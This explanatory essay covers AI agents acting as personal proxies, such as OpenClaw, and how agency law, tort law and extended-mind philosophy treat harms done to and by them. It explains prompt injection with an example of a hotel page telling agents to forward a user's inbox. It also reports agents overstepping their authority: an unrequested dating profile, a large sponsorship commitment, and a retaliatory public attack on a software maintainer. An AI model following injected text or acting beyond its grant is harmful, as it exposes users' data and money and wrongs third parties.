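# Harms done to and by AI agents acting as personal proxies

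## What a personal proxy is, and the ways it can be harmed or do harm

A personal proxy is an AI system that stands in for one identifiable person in dealings with other people, companies or software. Some proxies book flights, answer email and post messages through accounts their user has given them access to. Others chat or answer questions as a particular person would. Lawyers, secretaries and ghostwriters have long done similar work, and settled rules cover much of it. Those rules don't fit software well because a program owns nothing, so a court that ruled against it couldn't collect any money from it.

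Personal proxies raise the questions of who is wronged when someone deceives, manipulates or attacks a proxy, and who is accountable when a proxy harms someone else.

### Agents, twins and impostors

A delegated agent is a proxy that takes actions for a person using access or authority the person has given it. The access may be as narrow as a read-only view of a calendar or as wide as everything on a laptop. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without asking again. Unlike someone who has a chatbot draft an email and then decides whether to send it, this user has given up the final check.

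A digital twin is a proxy built to answer or behave as a particular person would. Some philosophers prefer the term "digital duplicate" because engineers and doctors already use "digital twin" in their own fields. A twin copies only part of the person, such as their voice, prose style or opinions. Social media stars have released chatbot versions of themselves to talk with their followers, and academics have made systems that draft papers in their own style.

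An impostor is a system or a human that passes as a particular person, or as that person's agent, without their consent. An impostor and a twin may be technically identical. For example, a voice clone made with the speaker's agreement is a twin, but it becomes an impostor when a fraudster plays it to the speaker's bank. Consent covers only the uses the person agreed to, so an actor who licenses a voice for audiobooks has not agreed to its use in selling insurance.

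One product can therefore fit more than one of these categories. An agent that answers its user's email in the user's own style, and signs with the user's name, is both a delegated agent and a digital twin. It can also drift towards the third category. In February 2026 a computer science student described how his agent had opened a dating profile for him and begun to screen matches. He had given the agent its access and set it up to explore platforms made for AI agents, but he had not explicitly told it to do this. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

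### How a personal agent works

The software in the student's case was OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It is a good example because its code and documentation are public. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a local gateway that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. For that study, six OpenClaw agents ran for two weeks while twenty researchers used them and tried to break them. Version 2.0 changed the installation, memory, automations and security (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026), but the basic parts remain.

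A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine or on a rented server, connects the model to messages and tools. When a message arrives, the gateway combines it with the agent's standing instructions and the recent conversation, then sends all of this text to the model. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a web page, reading a file or sending a message. The gateway carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model makes no further requests.

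The standing instructions are ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating rules, another for persona and tone, and another for the user's preferences, relationships and current projects. The gateway loads all of these in every session. A separate file of long-term memories is meant only for the owner's private session, not group chats. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can rewrite any of these files, including its own operating instructions. One bad conversation can therefore change what the agent does weeks later.

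An agent needs credentials to act on someone's accounts. OpenClaw keeps WhatsApp credentials, access tokens for other services and transcripts of past sessions in a folder on the machine where it runs. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets or private data. Much of that data concerns other people, since anyone who writes to the user may appear in a transcript.

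The agent also runs when nobody has written to it. A standard setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. The job wakes the model, gives it any checklist the user has set, and messages the owner if something needs attention. Shapira and colleagues found that in February 2026 scheduled tasks often failed to run and their agents mostly waited for detailed instructions. The developers have since replaced the wake-up mechanism used then.

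Finally, many people may be able to reach the agent. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that by default most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and that group chats work from a list of approved participants. Once senders are approved, little separates one from another. OpenClaw's security guidance warned in May 2026 that if several people can message an agent with tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". It also said that, by default, commands for a trusted single user run on the host machine without an approval prompt. The design assumed one trusted operator, which OpenClaw had widened by July to include a team whose members trust each other. A personal agent of this kind has no built-in way to tell who is entitled to what. Shapira and colleagues made it a rule of their own study that displayed identity "should not be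 conflated with verified authority."

### Prompt injection

An outsider can steer an agent without contacting it or its user, by placing instructions in text the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the material the agent looks up as one run of text, and may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a comparison of hotels, and one hotel's page might contain a line telling AI agents to forward the user's inbox to a certain address. An agent that follows that instruction would leak the user's email.

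OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* stresses that locking down the chat channels does not remove the risk, because web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions. The software labels outside content as untrusted and strips out character sequences that some models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, which an attacker could use to forge an instruction from the user. Newer models resist injection much better than older ones, but attackers who adapt their methods still get through. The developers therefore also recommend hard limits, such as a sandbox, which users must turn on themselves, to restrict what the agent's commands can access.

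Under OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance, its developers usually close bug reports about a successful prompt injection unless the report also shows a way past an access rule, a policy or the sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since the developers can't guarantee that prompt injection will never succeed, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss when it does.

### The parties, and what they can complain of

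Five roles recur in disputes over personal proxies.

- The principal is the person whom the proxy represents. This is usually also the "owner" in the vocabulary of Shapira and colleagues, meaning the human who configures the agent and can revoke its permissions. The two can differ, as when a daughter sets up an agent for her father.
- The provider supplies the model or the agent product. With OpenClaw these are separate bodies: a foundation looks after the agent software, and a company such as Anthropic supplies the model.
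- The platform is the website or service on which the proxy acts, for instance a booking site or a messaging app.
- A third party is anyone other than the principal with whom the proxy deals or whom it affects. Some third parties never deal with the proxy at all, such as a friend whose letters sit in the principal's inbox.
- The attacker is whoever sets out to turn the proxy against its principal or against others.

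Harming people means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating a claim they hold, such as a claim to honest dealing or to privacy. Either can happen without the other. If an agent books a room at a fair price and the price falls the next day, the principal has lost money, but nobody has wronged them. If a stranger copies the principal's files and never opens them, the stranger has wronged the principal, even though the principal may be no worse off.

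An attacker can also damage the proxy itself, for example by corrupting its memory files. The principal then has grounds for complaint, much as they would if someone broke into their office and altered their records. People disagree about whether the software could have a complaint of its own. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that their agents have inner experience or moral agency, and they use "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions.

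To "answer for" a proxy can mean being responsible for what it does or being liable for it. People are responsible for an outcome when it makes sense to blame them for it or to ask them to justify what they did. They are liable when the law makes them pay or otherwise bear the consequences. An employer who has done nothing wrong can still be liable for an employee's careless driving, under the rule of vicarious liability. Someone who breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plants is to blame but will rarely owe damages.

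Agents make both hard to determine, because often no person chose the harmful step. In Yao's account, the user gives an instruction, the agent breaks it into smaller goals, and then it chooses tools, looks at the results and revises its goals. At any of these points, the agent can depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both.

### Three cases about Maya

Maya, an invented user, has a personal agent like OpenClaw. It has access to her email, files and a payment card, and permission to post from her accounts.

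In the holiday case, Maya tells her agent to book a holiday for at most $5,000. A travel company's sales agent, also an AI, offers a nonrefundable package for $4,800 and describes the hotel as on the beach, though it is several miles inland. Maya's agent accepts and pays, and she learns the truth from the confirmation. Maya is the most obvious victim, though she never read the false description. Her card issuer might also have a complaint if it refunds her, as might an honest hotel that lost the booking. The travel company might be responsible, as might the firm that supplied its sales agent, the booking platform, or the provider of Maya's agent if a competent product would have checked the address. Some would also hold Maya responsible because she handed over the card and set no condition except the price.

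A real incident comes close to this one. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Unlike his agent, Maya's stayed within its instructions, so her dispute concerns the seller's falsehood and whether a seller can deceive a buyer when only software read the lie.

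In the files case, someone opens an account under Maya's name and photograph, tells her agent that she has lost her phone, and asks for a folder of documents. The agent sends the folder, which includes a letter in which a friend described a medical diagnosis. Maya might be wronged by both the use of her identity and the loss of her files. The friend, who never agreed to let any agent read the letter, might be wronged too. The first candidate for responsibility is the impostor, if anyone can find them. Other candidates are the provider, for the way the agent handles identity, and the messaging platform that hosted the false account. Maya may be a defendant as well as a victim, because she left the letter within the agent's reach. Shapira and colleagues staged both parts of this case in their laboratory, with outsiders who posed as an agent's owner and outsiders who tried to get private information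 out of an agent's mailbox.

The accusation case may involve no attacker. Maya is unhappy with a tradesman's work and tells her agent to deal with it. The agent publishes a review under her name that falsely states he has a fraud conviction, and customers cancel. The review might wrong both the tradesman and Maya, who never saw it. Readers who relied on it could also complain. Maya, the provider and the review site might each be held responsible. So might a rival of the tradesman, if the agent took the false claim from a page the rival had planted.

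Yao describes a similar case from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom, including freedom to blog, and had not reviewed the post. Maya's instruction to "deal with it" was vaguer. It might cover a public review or only a private complaint to the tradesman, but she didn't ask for a lie under either reading.

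## Agency and tort law: when a principal answers for a proxy

If Maya had told a human assistant to "deal with" the tradesman, American lawyers would start with agency law, which covers what happens when one person acts for another, and tort law, which covers the harm that may follow. Judges developed both, mostly state by state. The standard summary of the agency rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts treat as authoritative although no legislature enacted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives its main provisions. These rules assume that the agent is a person, and scholars disagree about whether and how they should apply when the agent is a program.

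### Authority

Under the Restatement, agency arises when a principal shows that she wants an agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. Giving someone money does not create agency. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes a company that gave a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship. When a woman sued over a post that linked her to looted paintings, the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because the contract gave it no control over the site's content.

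An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and actions, even if that goes beyond the literal instruction. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and takes a phone call before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The boss probably has to cover the $150, since the assistant could reasonably believe that speed mattered more than price. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) consider a boss who sets a $100 limit. An assistant who spends $150 anyway may have to pay the extra $50.

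Apparent authority protects third parties when something the principal said or did leads them to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. DeMott recounts a case in which a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who wrote from an email address at the firm Recovery Express. His cheque for $115,757 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had let him share its office and given him the address. The court refused to make the firm pay, reasoning that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

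A message from Maya's account is therefore weak evidence that she authorised a large purchase. A hotel would have a much better case if Maya had told it that her assistant handles all her bookings, even if she had privately capped the price. DeMott cites an older case in which Thomas Edison's recording company sent an agent to engage singers for recitals. The company had authorised him to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised ordinary, unconditional ones. The court made the company pay because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. By the same reasoning, a spending cap that exists only in an agent's settings may not protect the user from a seller who reasonably relied on the agent. Switching the agent off does not immediately end the user's exposure, because apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe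 the agent is authorised.

An impostor who opens an account in Maya's name has neither kind of authority, since Maya did nothing to create the false belief. But if she learns that people are relying on the impostor and takes no reasonable steps to warn them, those who suffer losses as a result can hold her liable under the Restatement.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this approval binds the principal as if the agent had had authority all along. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, the principal must consciously decide to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. The act must also have been done by an agent or someone who claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement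 Third, Agency* reports a suit over an unlawful advertising text message, which the defendants could not have ratified because the firm that sent it was not their agent.

### Knowledge and loyalty

The law generally treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's task. This rule, called imputation, stops people from avoiding knowledge by acting through someone else. It usually does not apply when the agent is acting against the principal's interests, though the law still protects outsiders who dealt in good faith.

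Imputation could decide the holiday case. Suppose Maya's agent had opened a map showing the hotel several miles inland before it paid. If a human travel agent had seen that map, the seller could argue that Maya knew the truth and nobody deceived her. That argument is harder to make when the agent is a program. The map may have been buried in thousands of lines of text and had no effect on what the model did, and it isn't clear that Maya should be treated as knowing what was in a file she never opened. If an attacker had planted instructions to ignore the map, the closest comparison would be a disloyal agent, and a seller who had lied about the beach could hardly claim to have dealt in good faith.

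The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a commission from the other side, secretly work for it, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. The principal can consent to such conduct, but only if the agent discloses the material facts and the consent covers a specific transaction or type of transaction. Desai and Riedl apply this duty to the case of a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission on the more expensive one. The user has stayed within budget and may never find out. A human buyer who did this without the user's consent would have breached the duty of loyalty.

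Desai and Riedl found the same tension in the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. They argue that if a shop deployed a model under those rules and secretly instructed it to favour the shop's own goods, the model would legally be the shop's agent, not the shopper's.

### When a principal pays for harm

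According to Open Casebook, a free collection of law teaching materials, an agent is always liable for its own torts. A victim who also wants money from the principal needs a further legal ground.

One reason a principal may be liable is her own fault. She may have authorised or ratified the wrong, or been careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. The law on careless choice is narrower for independent contractors, who agree to deliver a result and decide for themselves how to do it. The rule, quoted in a ruling published by FindLaw, covers only physical harm to third persons, so a tradesman who lost customers could not rely on it.

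Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not at fault. Under the Restatement, an agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, even if the work is unpaid. An employee acts outside the scope of employment when doing something independent that is not meant to serve the employer at all, which lawyers call a frolic. A misguided attempt to help the employer is still within the scope. If Maya's human assistant lied about the tradesman to punish him on her behalf, Maya would probably have to pay, even though she had done nothing wrong. She probably would not have to if the assistant lied because of a private grudge. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's torts.

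A principal may also be liable for a wrong that an agent commits by using apparent authority. In Open Casebook's example, a shop owner tells customers that a helper will assist with a bicycle sale. The helper claims that the bicycle is made of vibranium, a fictional metal, and the owner is liable for the fraud. The travel company in the holiday case would be in much the same position if its sales agent were human, because it put that agent forward to describe hotels and the agent described one falsely.

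### Why a program does not fit

The law sets few requirements for agents. DeMott notes that even a child too young to make a binding contract can make one for an adult principal. But an agent has to be a person in the legal sense, able to hold rights and owe duties. Kleinberger's treatise on agency law (2011) states that a machine or program cannot be an agent. Software cannot agree to serve anyone, nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. DeMott classes the "electronic agent" with typewriters and fax machines, as an instrument of whoever uses it, and finds that American statutes on electronic agents treat it the same way.

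Treating software as an instrument helps some victims and hurts others. A company that faxes an order cannot blame the fax machine, and by the same reasoning Maya cannot disown a booking by saying that her software made it. But in tort, nobody is vicariously liable for a fax machine. Its owner is liable for her own carelessness, and its maker may be liable for a defect. A person harmed by an AI agent can therefore be worse off than one harmed by an employee, because the agent cannot be sued and the person it works for does not have to pay unless she was at fault.

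*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that a trainer, a host, a developer and a user all shape what an AI agent does, and that the user cannot see or change most of what the others have done. Outsiders can also shape it through prompt injection. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows how much the legal roles vary between products. A traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap flight is the third party, since the agent works for the airline. When a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book, the agency is the author's agent. On this account, a coding assistant that updates someone's blog under the owner's name is nobody's agent.

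That paper concludes that if anyone is the legal agent, it must be the company that provides the service, with full responsibility for what its software does. Courts have shown some openness to this idea. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling that let job applicants pursue a claim that the vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The idea fits a company that offers to represent people much better than it fits Maya's case. She runs free software on her own laptop with a model from another company, and neither the foundation behind the software nor the model's maker has agreed to represent her.

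### Competing proposals

Lior (2021), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, accepts that agency is an imperfect analogy for AI systems but argues that it is the best available, ahead of products, animals and legal persons. If AI systems are like employees, their principals should pay for the harm the systems do, even when the principals are not at fault. Victims would not have to prove which prompt or part of the training went wrong, and principals could not keep the benefits of delegation while leaving others with the losses.

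It is hard to say who the employer is. If it is Maya, she is liable for defects she could neither see nor fix, and if it is the provider, it is liable for instructions it never saw. Cheong and colleagues add that courts test the scope of employment by looking at human failings and personal motives. They note that a sailor's drunkenness fell within the scope in one well-known case, while a truck driver's might not. An AI agent has no private life that could take it outside the scope of its work. This seems a weaker objection than the difficulty of identifying the employer, since a court could just as well conclude that everything the agent does is within scope. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own compliance system, still describe strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open legal question. They warn that strict liability would deter people from using agents if users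 had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy altogether, arguing that AI agents cannot meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On disclosure, for example, they cite a study in which the computing resources an agent used on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs, so the agent couldn't tell its user in advance what a job would cost. On care, they cite tests of 14 leading agents, which found that accuracy had improved more over 18 months than consistency had.

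This evidence supports less than the paper claims. A lawyer who misses deadlines and gives bad estimates is still the client's agent, which is why the client can sue. Poor performance shows that an agent would often break its duties, but it doesn't show that the agent can't owe them, and performance may improve. The number of parties is not decisive either, because the Restatement already has rules for subagents and for agents with several principals. The paper's point about enforcement is stronger. Human agents keep their duties partly because they fear losing money, work or their reputation, and software has none of these to lose, however much the models improve.

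Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different gap in their 2024 article *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what someone meant. Fraud, for instance, usually requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. If a program has no intentions, a company could escape such rules by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They would hold "the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the technology" responsible, in a passage quoted by Desai and Riedl.

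An objective standard would help in the holiday case, where the travel company could otherwise argue that nobody meant to lie about the beach. It would do less for the tradesman, because private individuals who sue for defamation in the United States can usually win already by proving carelessness. The standard also shows only that someone fell short, not how to divide the loss among the people who "design, deploy, offer and use" Maya's agent, who include Maya, the foundation and the model's maker.

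Yao proposes dividing liability according to how the user and the agent worked together. Where the user directs each step, Yao treats the AI as a tool, and ordinary product law applies. Where the user sets a goal and the agent picks the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, and liability for dangerous means falls mainly on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. Where the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, Yao calls this a frolic, which frees the user from liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

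A court would sort cases by reading the agent's log and asking four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did it cross a high-risk line without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or by affecting a third party?

Yao would also require developers to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, signs of how certain the agent is, regular checks against the user's goals, and logs that reveal tampering.

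The scheme gives courts something concrete to examine, but its analogies are weak. DeMott rejects the comparison with a frolic and argues that a malfunctioning program leaves its user in the same legal position as any other faulty instrument would. The contractor comparison is doubtful because the Restatement's test is whether a principal has the right to control how the work is done, and users of a personal agent generally have that right. Maya can rewrite her agent's operating rules, limit its tools or stop it halfway. She therefore looks like an employer who chose not to supervise, and employers are vicariously liable. The contractor rule concerns torts, so it cannot settle whether Sebastian Heyneman owed the sponsorship fee that his agent agreed to in Davos, which is a question of authority. The log may also be less reliable than Yao assumes, because OpenClaw keeps it on the user's machine,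 and the user is a likely defendant.

Desai and Riedl focus on preventing harm rather than deciding who is liable for it. They use agency law to identify what can go wrong and ask engineers to design against each problem. To keep agents within their authority, they rely largely on the interfaces through which programs reach online services. These interfaces can require proof of identity and payment and can reject suspicious requests. To address loyalty, they want developers to train models to avoid conflicts of interest as well as to be helpful, harmless and honest. They also want research on when an agent should ask its user for clarification or approval, since having to confirm every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

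These measures could prevent a good deal of unauthorised spending, but they would do much less about the false review. A review site can check that Maya's account is real, but it cannot easily check whether the tradesman has a conviction. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can run any command a person could, which lets it bypass some of the limits they describe. Some harm will still occur, and the design goals do not determine who must pay for it.

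The most radical proposal is to give AI systems some form of legal personhood. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons and can split up. An AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it is conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself, and a court seize and sell it, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it hurts someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

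Legal personhood has some appeal for an agent without an owner, but Maya's agent has an owner and no assets of its own to seize. A ship is also valuable and hard to replace, whereas anyone with a backup can restart an agent. Desai and Riedl fear that companies would use personhood to limit their own liability, and note that Air Canada has already tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's promises by calling the chatbot a separate legal entity. If the aim is to ensure that victims can be compensated, a law could require owners or providers to carry insurance without making the software a legal person.

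### The false review

The tradesman would sue for defamation. He would have to show that someone published a false and damaging statement about him and, in most states, that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. The review site is probably not liable, because federal law generally protects sites that host what others have written. If a rival planted the false conviction for agents to find, the rival is the most blameworthy defendant but may be hard to identify.

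Suppose first that Maya said only "deal with it", which did not authorise a lie. If her assistant were human, she would still be vicariously liable, because the assistant was running her errand under her control. If the AI agent is treated as an instrument, the tradesman has to show that Maya herself was careless. He could argue that she let software that could publish under her name handle a quarrel, and did not ask to see the text first. She could reply that the product was sold for such errands and never prompted her to confirm. Yao would look first to the developer or deployer, because an agent should need approval before making a factual accusation against a third party. Under strict liability of the kind Lior favours, care would not matter, and the dispute would be over whether Maya or the provider is the principal.

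Maya's position would be much worse under almost any of these approaches if she had ignored a warning. If the agent had flagged that the claim about the conviction came from a single anonymous page, or if it had posted something false the month before and she left its permissions unchanged, she would have failed to supervise a risk she knew about. The warning's specificity would matter a great deal. Yao argues that a permission screen at installation counts for little once an agent has been acting alone for weeks, and that even a user who knowingly switches on autonomous mode has not authorized it to make up accusations. The provider could therefore still be partly liable.

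If Maya read the review after it appeared and approved it, the outcome would depend on what she knew. With a human assistant, her approval would count as ratification if she knew the accusation was false. If she believed it, she could argue that she lacked the full knowledge ratification requires. Software may not count as an agent whose act she could ratify, so a court would more naturally ask whether she adopted the statement as her own by leaving it up under her name. Her belief that it was true would then help her only if she had a reasonable basis for it, and her AI agent's output might not be enough.

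If Maya had to pay, she might try to recover some of the money from the provider. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap what they owe users or to keep disputes out of court. Those terms would not bind the tradesman, who never agreed to them, so he may be able to pursue a claim against the provider more easily than Maya can.

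## Philosophical arguments about who is wronged

A court can decide that Maya owes the tradesman money without deciding whether anyone wronged Maya. Agency and tort law mostly determine who pays, but a person can have a moral complaint that no court would enforce. When someone lies to a personal proxy or breaks into it, the principal seems the obvious victim, but it is hard to say exactly how she has been wronged.

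### Lies that only the agent reads

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Suppose the travel company in the holiday case wrote the false description itself, knowing the hotel was miles from the beach. Maya's agent read the description and paid, and Maya then learned from the confirmation where the hotel really was. She never believed it was on the beach, so by this definition the company did not deceive her.

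The false description would have deceived the user if her agent had passed it on. Similarly, a swindler who lies to an interpreter deceives the client as soon as the interpreter translates the lie, whether or not the interpreter believes it. It is harder to say whether the client is deceived when an intermediary acts on a lie and reports only the result.

Maya had a false belief, that whatever her agent bought would be as described, but the company didn't cause her to hold it. She believed it before the company told her agent anything, and the company then made it false. A burglar who empties a house while its owners are abroad also makes their beliefs about their jewellery false, but nobody would say the burglar deceived them.

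Another reply is to apply the legal rule of imputation and treat whatever the agent took in as if Maya had taken it in. But that rule doesn't describe what anyone believes, and it would make Maya's moral complaint depend on whether the text her agent had loaded happened to include a map.

It seems better to accept that the company did not deceive Maya and to explain her complaint another way. She let her agent agree to purchases for her. The company used a falsehood to get the agent's agreement, then took $4,800 from her for something she had not agreed to buy. Someone who feeds metal slugs into a vending machine cheats its owner in much the same way, even though the machine has no beliefs and the owner may be asleep. Whether the law recognizes deception of a machine is a separate question.

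This explanation does not cover lies that change nothing. A booking site might tell every visitor that only two rooms are left when there are twenty. A visitor who reads this and books the room she would have booked anyway still has a small complaint, because the site tried to rush her with a lie. If only Maya's agent reads it, and books the same room at the same price, Maya has lost nothing and believes nothing false. She can object that the site was willing to cheat her, but it is hard to say what it did to her. The answer might be different if the agent's thinking were in some sense her own.

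### Attacks on the extended self

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defended active externalism, the view that things outside the body can play an active part in a person's thinking. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* recounts their best-known example. Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has early Alzheimer's disease, looks up the location in a notebook where he writes down what he will need to know. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

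If they are right, someone who writes a wrong address in Otto's notebook may give him a false belief before he next opens it. Someone who plants a falsehood in an agent's memory files might likewise deceive the user directly. The philosopher Orestis Palermos, a prominent defender of extended cognition, is more cautious. According to Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Palermos allows that Otto's notes may not be beliefs, and claims only that Otto's process of storing and retrieving information extends into the notebook. On this view, writing the false entry tampers with Otto's memory, but he doesn't form the false belief until he reads it.

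Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, ask whether damaging such a device could be an assault on its user. Their argument has two premises:

- Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
- External devices can partly make up a person's mental faculties, if they are integrated with the rest of her thinking in the right way.

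They conclude that intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly a personal assault. Chalmers has since concluded, similarly, that if the extended-mind hypothesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft (quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*).

Carter and Palermos support the first premise with a precedent in UK law that extends bodily injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They take this to define the body partly by what its parts do. But the precedent still refers to parts of the body, so it supports the premise only for someone who already accepts that a laptop could be one. Danaher makes a related point on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). In England and Wales, the more serious offences against the person require injuries such as broken skin or bones, although the law already counts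 a recognised mental illness as bodily harm.

The second premise needs a test for when a device is integrated. Carter and Palermos require the person and the device to influence each other continuously through feedback loops. A phone number saved on a SIM card fails this test because its owner only stores it and looks it up. Pen and paper can pass when someone is working through a hard calculation, because each line they write affects what they do next.

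In an example that illustrates the test, two people install the same malicious app, which wrecks both their laptops. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how they work. On this account, the hacker assaulted only the owner of the customized laptop.

A personal agent may pass or fail this test depending on how its owner uses it. Someone who drafts and revises with an agent all day may well be integrated with it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature, and this kind of use fits that description. But someone who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work overnight has almost no two-way exchange with it. People delegate to agents so that the agents can act alone, but the more an agent does alone, the weaker the case that attacking it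 means attacking its owner.

### The reply that it is only property or privacy

One objection to treating damage to a laptop as assault is that people can replace a laptop and restore its files, but cannot replace a damaged brain. Carter and Palermos reply that bionic legs may one day work as well as natural ones, and if being replaceable ruled out assault, cutting off someone's leg would then be mere property damage. They concede that, for now, damage to backed-up hardware may not count as assault, but argue that the problem then shifts to attacks on the backups and online accounts.

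That answers the point about replacement well, but the argument has other problems. Under their test, snatching someone's pen in the middle of a calculation might be an assault. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that the law could accept this, since battery already covers any unlawful use of force and nobody prosecutes the trivial cases.

In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues that calling damage to a device an assault may follow from calling the device part of the person, in which case it changes only the terminology. If the label is meant to show that the victim deserves more protection, Ruiz Rivera argues, it relies on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault is stronger than the right against property damage. Capriati objects that thoughts and stored data are different kinds of thing. Data can move between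 devices because someone has already put it into words, images or sound, whereas thoughts may never fit completely into language. He doubts that the law should treat tampering with someone's devices like manipulating their mind through torture.

Ruiz Rivera's first point is persuasive. The second is more doubtful, because most people would rather lose a window than be punched, even if the window cost more to fix than the injury. Carter and Palermos also have one very strong example in Neil Harbisson, an artist born able to see only in monochrome, who wears a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. The UK passport agency let him keep it on for his passport photograph. In 2012, police at a demonstration tried to pull it off his head. If they had made the device scramble colours without touching the rest of him, calling it "property damage" would seem far too mild.

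Harbisson's device gave him a sense, though, and he had worn it almost continuously since 2004. A program that answers email is much less intimate. Losing it can still do very serious harm if its owner depends on it, as some people with dementia depend on their phones to remember things. That dependence explains why wiping such a phone would be cruel, whether or not the phone is part of its owner.

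Privacy can also justify strong protection without any theory of extended minds. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on a warrantless phone search. Chief Justice Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see this as a step toward their view, but they acknowledge that the case did not make harming a phone an assault and claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

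### Acts the principal would never have chosen

A proxy can also leave its principal answerable for things she would never have done. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work to explain this. In this account, a proxy both "stands for" someone and can "stand in for" them. The word "cup" stands for a cup but can't stand in for one, since nobody can drink from it. Oat milk can stand in for cow's milk without representing it. Sweeney holds that only the actions of a full proxy, which does both, count as those of the person it represents.

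Even then, the arrangement has limits. In Sweeney's example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, and John's vote counts as Bill's. But if John picks a fight there, Bill is not responsible for the violence, because he asked John only to vote.

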